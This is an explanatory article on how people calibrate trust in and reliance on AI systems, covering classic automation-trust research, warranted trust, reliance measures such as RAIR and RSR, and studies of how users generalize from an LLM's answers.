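# Trust in AI Systems: How People Predict When an AI Is Reliable, and What Follows for Their Decisions

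## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and when is that trust calibrated?

Trust in AI is a topic in psychology, computer science and human factors engineering, the field that studies how people work with machines. It concerns how people judge when they can rely on an AI system's output. Right and wrong answers often look much the same, and few users can check every answer against another source. So users guess, and the quality of their decisions depends partly on how well they guess.

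For example, someone with a new prescription might ask a chatbot whether they can keep taking an over-the-counter painkiller. The chatbot is built on a large language model (LLM), a model that is trained on text and answers in natural language. The chatbot replies that the two drugs are safe together. The person can take the painkiller now or phone a pharmacist first.

Trust is an attitude, here the person's expectation that the chatbot will serve their goal when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them. Reliance is behaviour, here taking the painkiller because of the answer. Trustworthiness is how fit the system actually is for a given task, such as answering questions about drug interactions. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A person who trusts the answer may still phone the pharmacist because a mistake could put them in hospital, while someone who doubts it may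 take the tablet at midnight because the pharmacy is closed. Neither choice affects how often the chatbot answers such questions correctly.

People rely on an AI system appropriately when they follow it where it is right and not where it is wrong. Overreliance means following the system when they should not, and underreliance means not following it when they should.

Everyday speech blurs trust and reliance. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. The survey ran in December 2024 and January 2025, so it concerns models that have since been replaced. About one in nine respondents described adjusting their trust to the situation. One put it at 100% where a mistake would be acceptable and at 70–80% where the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes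 don't make a chatbot less accurate (unless the important questions also happen to be harder), but they do change how sure a person needs to be before acting. The respondent was describing a sensible way to decide when to rely on ChatGPT, but called it trust.

### Operators and their machines

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Research on this subject is older than chatbots and began with studies of people who supervised automated equipment. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea of calibrated trust to Muir's 1987 work on operators' trust in machines.

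In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had operators run a simulated process plant in two experiments. The operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they didn't. They also monitored automation less when they trusted it, so people who trust automation too much can miss the evidence that they should trust it less.

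Muir had also proposed that trust in a machine grows in stages, much as it does between people: the operator first finds the machine predictable, then dependable, and finally has faith in it. In the 1996 experiments, however, faith was important at the start. Neither order is well established, and FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. In that attempt, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout.

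In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is when an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, commonly because of too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. A clinic that replaced its pharmacist's phone line with a chatbot, and had a receptionist catch the errors, could be an example of abuse in this sense, even if the receptionist calibrated their trust carefully.

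### Lee and See's definition

In *Trust in automation* (2004), the reference point for much later work, Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and examined how much of it applies to machines. They also considered practical failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

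Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An "agent" here is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguish these using a standard sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance, so a researcher who defines trust as behaviour will mistake their effects for effects of trust.

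People base their trust in automation on three kinds of information: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. For the person with the painkiller, this might be the chatbot's earlier answers about medicines. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the task. The person might consider whether the chatbot looks the drugs up in an interaction database or answers from its training alone. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent, so the person might also consider whether the developer offers the chatbot for medical questions. People also infer one kind from another, for instance by taking a good record as a sign of a sound method. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information and can collapse quickly when it rests on only one.

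This scheme also explains the confusion over stages. Operators in the 1996 experiments read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of it at work, so they first based their trust on purpose. In Lee and See's account, the order depends on when each kind of information reaches the person. A new chatbot user is in a similar position, knowing the product's reputation but having no record of its answers.

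Lee and See then describe how well trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the system's capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability, and it is poor when capability varies a great deal but trust hardly changes. Specificity can be functional or temporal. When functional specificity is high, a person trusts or doubts particular functions of a system, and when it is low, they have one opinion of the whole system. When temporal specificity is high, their trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

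Overall accuracy is not enough to calibrate trust in an AI system, because accuracy can vary with the type of question. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that correctly answers 95% of questions about common drug pairs and 65% of questions about rare ones would be right 80% of the time overall if each type made up half of all questions.

| User | Expected accuracy, common pairs | Expected accuracy, rare pairs | Fit |
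|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 65% | Trust matches capability on both |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | Correct on average, with no resolution |
| Carla | 75% | 45% | Full resolution, but 20 points too low throughout |
| Dev | 98% | 95% | Slight overtrust on common pairs, severe overtrust on rare ones |

Ben would look well calibrated in a survey that asked only about the chatbot as a whole. But when he uses it, he is too suspicious of its answers about common pairs and too ready to accept its answers about rare ones, which is the more dangerous mistake. Carla's overall level of trust is wrong, but she knows which answers to check first. Only Ana is fully calibrated, because her trust matches the chatbot's reliability on each task.

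Functional specificity may be harder to achieve with a chatbot than in a plant. Muir and Moray found that distrust spread between two functions of the same automatic component but not to an independent component. A plant's components are visible, but a chatbot takes questions about medicines, tax and cooking through the same text box, and nothing on the screen shows where one competence ends and another begins.

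### Trust as prediction

Trusting a system with a task means expecting it to succeed. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea, arguing that people develop trust in order to anticipate how a system will behave when something is at risk. On this view, trust requires that the user have something to lose, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues searched a well-known collection of language datasets for tasks that take people real effort and where an error would do harm, and found only two or three.

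Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones, and that users need to know these patterns more than the model's overall accuracy. On a task with two possible answers, two models might each get half the cases right. One errs at random, so the user can't learn when to rely on it. The other errs in a pattern the user can learn. For example, it might be right for 90% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, with equally many of each. A user who knows this can follow the model for younger patients, do the opposite for older ones, and be right 90% of the time.

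A user therefore needs a mental model, a simplified picture of the system that they can use to predict what it will do and where it will fail. For the painkiller question, the model might be that the system is reliable on well-known drugs and unreliable on new ones. This model is crude and may be wrong, but it gives the user a reason to check some answers before others.

People apply habits from judging one another when they judge AI systems. We expect someone who can solve a hard problem to manage a related easy one. But AI systems can have jagged capabilities, meaning they succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy. A user who watches a chatbot correctly explain how the liver breaks down a drug will naturally expect it to read a dosing table without error. If the system is jagged, that inference fails, and it most misleads users who reason about the system as they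 would about a human expert.

Users may also predict different things about a system. They may predict the output itself, an ability researchers call simulatability and test by asking people to forecast what a model will produce for a given input. They may predict whether the output will be right. Or they may predict the system's conduct, such as whether it will keep health details private, treat groups of people equally, or stay within its assigned task. A person may be able to make one of these predictions but not the others. After a month of use, someone might foresee almost word for word that a chatbot will recommend seeing a doctor, yet have no idea whether its statement about two drugs is true. A pharmacist might be sure that the statement will be true without being able to guess its wording. Neither of them could tell from this what happens to the conversation afterwards.

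Jacovi and colleagues define trust in terms of contracts, drawing on philosophical work that treats trust as a belief that someone will keep a commitment. To trust a system is to believe that it will uphold a particular contract, such as giving correct answers, protecting privacy, or not discriminating. They insist that anyone making a claim about trust should state the contract. "I trust this chatbot" is incomplete until the speaker specifies what they trust it to do.

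### Trust that is right by luck

A person can have the right amount of trust for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues therefore define warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. A user's trust is warranted if it would change when someone altered the system's ability to uphold the contract. They propose testing this by measuring trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far it was warranted.

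A user might estimate the chatbot's accuracy on drug questions at 80% because the app looks professional, and happen to be right. This trust meets the standard of matching levels. But it is unwarranted by the causal standard, because the developer could replace the model with a much worse one behind the same screen and the user would still expect 80%. Jacovi and colleagues accept this result, noting that a trustworthy model can receive unwarranted trust without anyone being betrayed.

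Warranted trust and calibrated trust are different properties, although the literature often treats them as the same. Jacovi and colleagues mention "calibrated" as another name for "warranted" a few lines before they describe the lucky case. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) is more careful and allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Trust can also be warranted but badly calibrated, as when a user's estimate rises and falls with the system's real accuracy but is always ten points too high.

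A user who trusts a drug-interaction app because of its design may be right by luck for one task on one day, but staying right across a hundred tasks would take a long run of coincidences. The design is the same for common drug pairs and rare ones, so the user cannot use it to decide which answers to check. It also stays the same after an update, even if the app's reliability changes.

The causal definition seems too strict for a first guess about an unfamiliar product, when weak evidence is better than none. A professional-looking app is some evidence of quality, since a company with money for designers probably has money for engineers and testing. Jacovi and colleagues accept this correlation but still consider the resulting trust unwarranted, because the design does not cause the accuracy. The definition is about right for continued use, because by then better evidence exists. That evidence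 may be the system's reasoning, if the user can follow it and recognises it as sound, or its behaviour, as shown by test results, a record of past answers or the verdict of an expert who has examined it.

Distrust can be warranted in the same way. A person who doubts the chatbot on rare drugs because it does badly on them has warranted distrust. This is a good outcome because it lets people use an imperfect system for the things it can do.

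### Can one trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a version of this view that goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 work, in which we merely rely on inanimate things, such as a stool that we expect to bear our weight. We may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but we are only hurt and annoyed when the stool breaks, because we never thought it had intentions. If a chatbot is like the stool, it is a mistake to speak of trusting it, and perhaps a harmful one, because doing so suggests that the chatbot has made a commitment.

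Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, and that this matters when purpose is the ground for trust, because between people that kind of trust depends on loyalty and goodwill. They answer that designers build automation for a purpose, so it embodies their intentions, and that people attribute motives to machines anyway, especially machines that speak. Jacovi and colleagues rely on the second point, arguing that "reliance" is the wrong word for people's relation to AI models because people treat the models as if they had intentions.

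This shows that people have an attitude resembling trust, but not that the attitude is fitting. It also has the odd implication that two users who expect the same accuracy from the same chatbot and act the same way would differ in whether they trust it if only one of them thought of it as someone rather than something. The designers' intentions do not settle the matter either, because Jacovi and colleagues classify trust that comes from faith in the developer as indirect trust between people.

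A better reply is to accept the philosophers' richer sense of "trust" and point out that the decision about the painkiller doesn't require it. The person needs an expectation about something that matters to them, and that expectation can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone could betray them. The companies that build and deploy the system then bear the obligations and the blame. Still, the philosophers' distinction does seem to have a psychological counterpart. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan that Lee and See describe, participants could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Their willingness to delegate depended on how they thought others saw them only when they believed they were delegating to a person.

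### Is calibrated trust anything more than reliance?

The other objection comes from within the field. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people follow the AI's advice. If so, many findings reported as being about trust are actually about reliance.

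This is a fair criticism of how trust is measured. A study that records only whether people followed the advice would count the person who phones the pharmacist as distrustful, when they may have thought the answer very probably right but the risk still too high. In that case, trying to change their behaviour by raising their trust would be a mistake, because low trust wasn't the reason they phoned. But trust and use are still distinct. Muir and Moray collected ratings of trust separately from records of use, and found a strong correlation between the two. They can also diverge, as in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Lee and See, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

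Benk and Sokol mainly argue that calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known and there is a correct answer to compare with, but that researchers have also applied it to "large-world" problems, where goals are unsettled and some outcomes are unknowable. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the recommendation was perfectly calibrated, but that had little to do with whether taking the path was a better decision than waiting or turning back.

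The notion of a contract answers part of this. The tool was trustworthy about which path was shorter, and the hiker went wrong by treating that as advice about which path to take. Asking "trust it to do what?" would have exposed the difference. Similarly, a person can have calibrated trust in a chatbot about whether two drugs interact, because that question has an answer. Whether to keep taking painkillers at all is a different sort of question, because it depends on the pain, the side effects and what the person wants from the next few months. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for the first sort, and they admit that their alternative, judging a decision by the process that led to it, will strike many people as absurd when the hiker ends up injured.

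The contract does not help when nobody can say what would count as upholding it. Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change the user's preferences during a conversation, and so change the standard the user would judge its advice by. For such decisions, there may be no level of trustworthiness that the user's trust could match.

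## How can one tell whether someone relied on an AI appropriately?

When a question has a right answer, researchers can compare how people used an AI's advice with how they should have used it. Most use an experiment that psychologists developed to study how people take advice from one another. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this design or a longer version of it.

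The first answer shows what the participant would have done without the AI. Suppose a pharmacy student has to say whether two drugs are safe together, and a chatbot wrongly answers that they are. If the student's final answer is also "safe", they may have dropped a correct answer because of the chatbot, or they may have made the same mistake before seeing its reply. On a yes-or-no question, the possible outcomes are these:

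| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly switches |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly holds firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Right | Usually right | The AI confirms a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Usually wrong | The AI confirms a mistake |

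*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) counts only the first four rows as evidence about reliance. When the student and the chatbot agree from the start and the student keeps their answer, nobody can tell whether the student relied on the chatbot or on their own judgment. Nearly half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, mostly the earlier ones, instead compared the advice with only the final answer. By that method, the last row also counts as overreliance.

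### What the common measures leave out

The simplest measure is a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. These ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether people had followed the right recommendations.

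Agreement rate is the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It will be high whenever the two tend to give the same answers, even if the person never looks at the AI's advice. Switch rate avoids this problem because it includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer. But a switch from right to wrong raises it as much as a switch from wrong to right.

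For numerical estimates, researchers can use weight of advice, which is how far the person moved divided by how far they were from the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Say someone guesses that a flat will sell for £300,000, the AI estimates £400,000, and the person settles on £350,000. The weight of advice is 0.5. If the flat sells for £390,000, they should have moved further, and if it sells for £310,000, they should have kept their first guess, but the weight is 0.5 either way. Averaging the weight over many estimates loses even more information, because an average of 0.5 could come from someone who always moves halfway to the AI's estimate, or from someone who adopts half of its estimates outright and ignores the rest.

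Sixteen of the 22 studies reported accuracy, which does depend on who was right, but people can reach the same accuracy in different ways. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers that DeepSeek R1, an LLM from early 2025, had given to exam problems too hard for them to check. Half of the answers were wrong. One group read the model's reasoning, another read arguments for and against each answer, and both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The group that read the reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers and, as its accuracy implies, about 55% of the wrong ones. The other group accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

 

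With only 25 people per group, that difference may be chance, but nobody could have seen it from the accuracy figures.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios, one for each kind of disagreement:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

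Someone who scored 1 on both would switch exactly when they should. Underreliance lowers RAIR, and overreliance lowers RSR.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the advice had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%, which means they switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. They could barely tell the two apart. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly reflected how seldom participants switched at all. A second group, which also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict, switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time. The two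 groups' trust ratings were almost identical.

The two ratios therefore need to be read together. Someone who switches at random will have a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 1, and a higher total means they can tell right advice from wrong, at least to some extent. If a study reports only one ratio, a general shift towards the AI could look like an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR.

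A single combined score can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but there was no evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than not, people can raise such a score just by following it more.

### When a person and an AI together beat the AI

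Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right alone, while the AI gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, the cases divide as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

Assume that the person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. They will then be right in the 56 cases and wrong in the 6, and the rest depends on what they do in the 38 disagreements:

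team score = 56 + 24 × RAIR + 14 × RSR

With a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.5, the score is 56 + 16.8 + 7 = 79.8, which is well above the person's 70 but just below the AI's 80. With a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.7, the score is 85. The highest possible score is 94, because neither the person nor the AI had the right answer in the other six cases.

To beat the AI, the team has to score more than 80, which is 56 + 24. Subtracting 56 from both sides and rearranging gives the condition:

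14 × RSR > 24 × (1 − RAIR)

The left side is the number of cases the person saves by rejecting wrong advice, and the right side is the number they lose by rejecting correct advice. With a RAIR of 0.7, they lose 7.2 cases, so they need an RSR above 0.51 to save more than they lose. Someone who rejects half of the advice at random saves 7 cases and loses 12. Because the AI is right in most of the disagreements, rejecting its advice at random always loses more cases than it saves. Even someone who can partly tell correct advice from wrong advice may lose more than they save. For example, a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.5 add up to more than 1, which is better than random, but the person still saves 7 cases and loses 7.2.

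The ceiling depends on how many errors the person and the AI share. The person makes 30 errors and the AI makes 20. If they share *b* of these, only the AI is right in 30 − *b* cases, only the person is right in 20 − *b*, and the ceiling is 100 − *b*.

| Both wrong | Only AI right | Only person right | Ceiling | RSR needed to beat the AI when RAIR is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 100 | Above 0.45 |
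| 6 | 24 | 14 | 94 | Above 0.51 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 85 | Above 0.90 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 80 | Impossible |

If the person who scored 79.8 shared no errors with the AI, they would score 81 and beat it without becoming any better at judging its advice. An AI that makes different mistakes from its user can be a better advisor than an equally accurate one that makes the same mistakes. But this helps only users who can tell good advice from bad. If someone switches to the AI's answer at random, the overlap in errors doesn't affect their expected score.

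### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who follows seven out of ten recommendations from an AI that is right seven times out of ten. With the same 70% agreement rate, the person gets every decision right if they override the three wrong recommendations, but only 40% right if they override three correct ones.

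Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use decision theory to separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They begin by noting that teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow it more, but that most of the errors researchers count come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. Both are true of the person who scored 79.8. They would have done slightly better by always following the AI, yet a count based on final answers would show 13 cases of overreliance (including the six shared errors) and only about seven of underreliance.

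Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare the person with two ideal decision-makers, who see the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. The first chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The second must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the best cases for doing so. The reliance loss is the gap in expected payoff between the two ideals, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the second ideal and the real person, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

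Suppose three people face the same 100 cases and give the same first answers. Suppose also that the details of each case are enough to show whether the person or the AI is right, so the unrestricted ideal scores 94.

| Person | Switches, out of 38 | To right advice | To wrong advice | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 24 | 17 | 7 | 80 | 0 | 14 |
| Finn | 24 | 21 | 3 | 88 | 0 | 6 |
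| Grace | 38 | 24 | 14 | 80 | 14 | 0 |

Ella and Finn both end up agreeing with the AI in 86 cases out of 100, which is exactly as often as they should. Finn scores higher because he is better at choosing when to follow it. Grace gets the same score as Ella, but her problem is that she follows the AI too often, since she always follows it. Raising or lowering Ella's overall trust wouldn't help her. She needs some way to tell which answers to doubt. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most a person and an AI could gain together over the better of the two alone, which here is 94 − 80 = 14.

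Guo and colleagues applied this method to three experiments published between 2019 and 2021, before LLM chatbots were in wide use. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had led participants to overrely on it. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little, and that most of their loss came from poor discrimination. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

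In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, either before seeing the AI's prediction or with it already in view. Those who first answered alone had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer, as the standard design does, may therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, and that many real decisions involve no separate first answer.

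### Reasonable choices that turn out badly

RAIR and RSR are based on the outcome of each choice, so a sensible decision that happened to go wrong can lower someone's score. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and contrast it with strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better, given what was known at the time. Guo and colleagues adopt this distinction.

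Suppose that in the 38 disagreements, the pharmacy student can tell only whether the drug is common or rare. The AI is right in 18 of the 20 cases with common drugs, and the student is right in 12 of the 18 with rare ones. A student who follows the AI on common drugs and keeps their own answer on rare ones scores 56 + 18 + 12 = 86, and nobody with the same information could expect to do better. Yet judged by outcomes, that student has overrelied twice and underrelied six times. If Finn had only this information, his 88 would be partly luck.

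Schemmer and colleagues accept that random errors will keep people from scoring 1 on both ratios. They call reliance appropriate if the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, so the student's 86 would pass. But a student who couldn't tell at all who was right when they disagreed with the AI would do best to follow it every time. That student would score 80, the same as the AI, and so fail the test despite making the best choice available.

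A similar problem arises when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly calling two drugs safe is ten times as bad as wrongly calling them unsafe. A student should then answer "safe" only when the chance that this answer is right is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. If the chatbot says "safe" and is 85% likely to be right, the student should still answer "unsafe". The chatbot will be right in 85% of such cases, and a count of errors would record each of those as underreliance.

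Outcome-based measures are a poor way to judge a single choice, but they are still a fair way to compare groups who see the same cases with equal stakes, because luck tends to even out over many decisions.

Guo and colleagues' method largely avoids the problem in principle, because their ideal decision-maker has the same information as the person and takes costs into account. The problem is harder to avoid in practice when every case is a different piece of text, because researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues therefore let the ideal decision-maker learn from the actual outcomes, which amounts to hindsight. In the student's case, this would raise the ideal score from 86 to 94 and count eight unavoidable errors as losses. They report that a more cautious version, which grouped similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

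Both standards assume that the options are fixed. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures were designed for advice that a person either accepts or rejects, whereas a chatbot's reply may be partly right, and its user may keep only part of it. Benk and Sokol object to Guo and colleagues' framework, as they do to calibrated trust, because it needs a problem with known options and outcomes. People can apply a rule, proceed in small steps or ask someone else instead of deciding whether to follow an AI, and researchers cannot record those choices if participants can answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

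## How do people guess where an AI will succeed from what they have seen it do?

Measures such as RAIR and RSR apply after a user has seen an AI's answer, but the user first has to decide whether to ask the AI at all. Suppose a chatbot has correctly explained to a father why he shouldn't take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, and he now wants to know how much paracetamol to give his four-year-old. He has never seen the chatbot answer a question about children's doses, so he has to guess from its ibuprofen answer whether it will get this one right.

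Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. Before seeing any answers, a person has a belief, b(x | f), about how likely model f is to answer question x correctly. After seeing the model's answer to another question, x′, they revise that belief to b(x | x′, f). For the father, x′ is the question about ibuprofen and x is the one about the dose. The function describes what people come to believe, whether or not they are right.

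### How a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is the share of the set that question x makes up, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then:

benchmark performance = Σ p(x) × t(x)

Users choose their own questions, and they choose partly by what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of question x among the questions that people actually give to model f:

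human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x)

They illustrate the difference with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user tries both models. He correctly concludes that Model A is good only for arithmetic, but Model B's successes lead him to think that it can do all of mathematics. If he has equally many questions of each kind, the result is this:

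| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | What the user asks it | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Arithmetic only | 100% |
| Model B | Right | Wrong | Right | All three | 67% |

Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question, yet it is less accurate in use. That doesn't always make it the worse choice. Out of 30 questions, Model B gives the user 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while Model A gives him 10 right answers and leaves him to answer the other 20 some other way. If leaving those questions unanswered does him no harm, he is worse off with Model B only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is surely true for questions about children's medicine doses, but may not be for birthday present ideas.

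Vafa and colleagues also prove that whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions would make the better model do worse. The proof shows only that such a pattern of choices is possible, so the researchers ran a survey to find out how people actually generalize.

### What one answer changes

Respondents first estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of LLM test questions, and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey didn't name any model. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgements.

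In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs changed nobody's belief. For example, seeing an LLM answer a question about a television sitcom tells people little about whether it can add. So the researchers ran the main survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. Belief changes are therefore much more common in the data than among random pairs.

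BERT's predictions had an AUC of 0.81 on a final set of 492 pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT would assign the first a higher probability of change 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor given only whether the first answer was right reached an AUC of 0.60, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. So people's inferences follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about. But 0.81 is probably too high for everyday questions, because the researchers drew the final set from pairs that their predictor had already rated as very likely or very unlikely to change beliefs.

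Wrong answers change people's beliefs about an AI more than right ones do. For random pairs of questions, BERT's estimates of the chance of a change in belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. If an LLM correctly answers a basic question about colour, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether it can handle advanced chemistry, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong.

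### GPT-4 and the 99% threshold

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well eight LLMs lived up to the expectations they created. They sampled 500 pairs of questions, used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing each model's answer to one of them, and checked whether the model got the other one right. A belief of b earned these points:

- b if the model was right
- α × (1 − b) if the model was wrong

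The weight α is how many times as much a wrong answer matters as a right one. A user with weight α relies on the model only when their belief that it will answer correctly is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers scaled the totals so that every model's score lay between 0 and 1.

| Threshold for using the model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
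| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, while Alpaca did the reverse. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models, and that this is harmful when mistakes have serious consequences.

The results support a weaker conclusion, because the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is so small that it may be chance. When α is 99, wrong answers account for nearly all of the score, so the score is roughly the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. That doubt was just under 38% for GPT-4 and about 39% for Alpaca, which means people would give either model a better than 60% chance of correctly answering questions it got wrong. The scaling also cancels out GPT-4's main advantage, which is that it makes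 fewer mistakes. These figures are also BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, since nobody asked the respondents about these particular answers.

The survey contains direct examples of people being misled. Respondents raised their expectations after seeing a correct answer to a question about Hume's moral philosophy. Llama-2 (70B) answered that question correctly but failed to identify which of two short stories described an obviously wrong act. It also kept track of the players' positions in one puzzle about a football team but lost track in another with almost the same wording.

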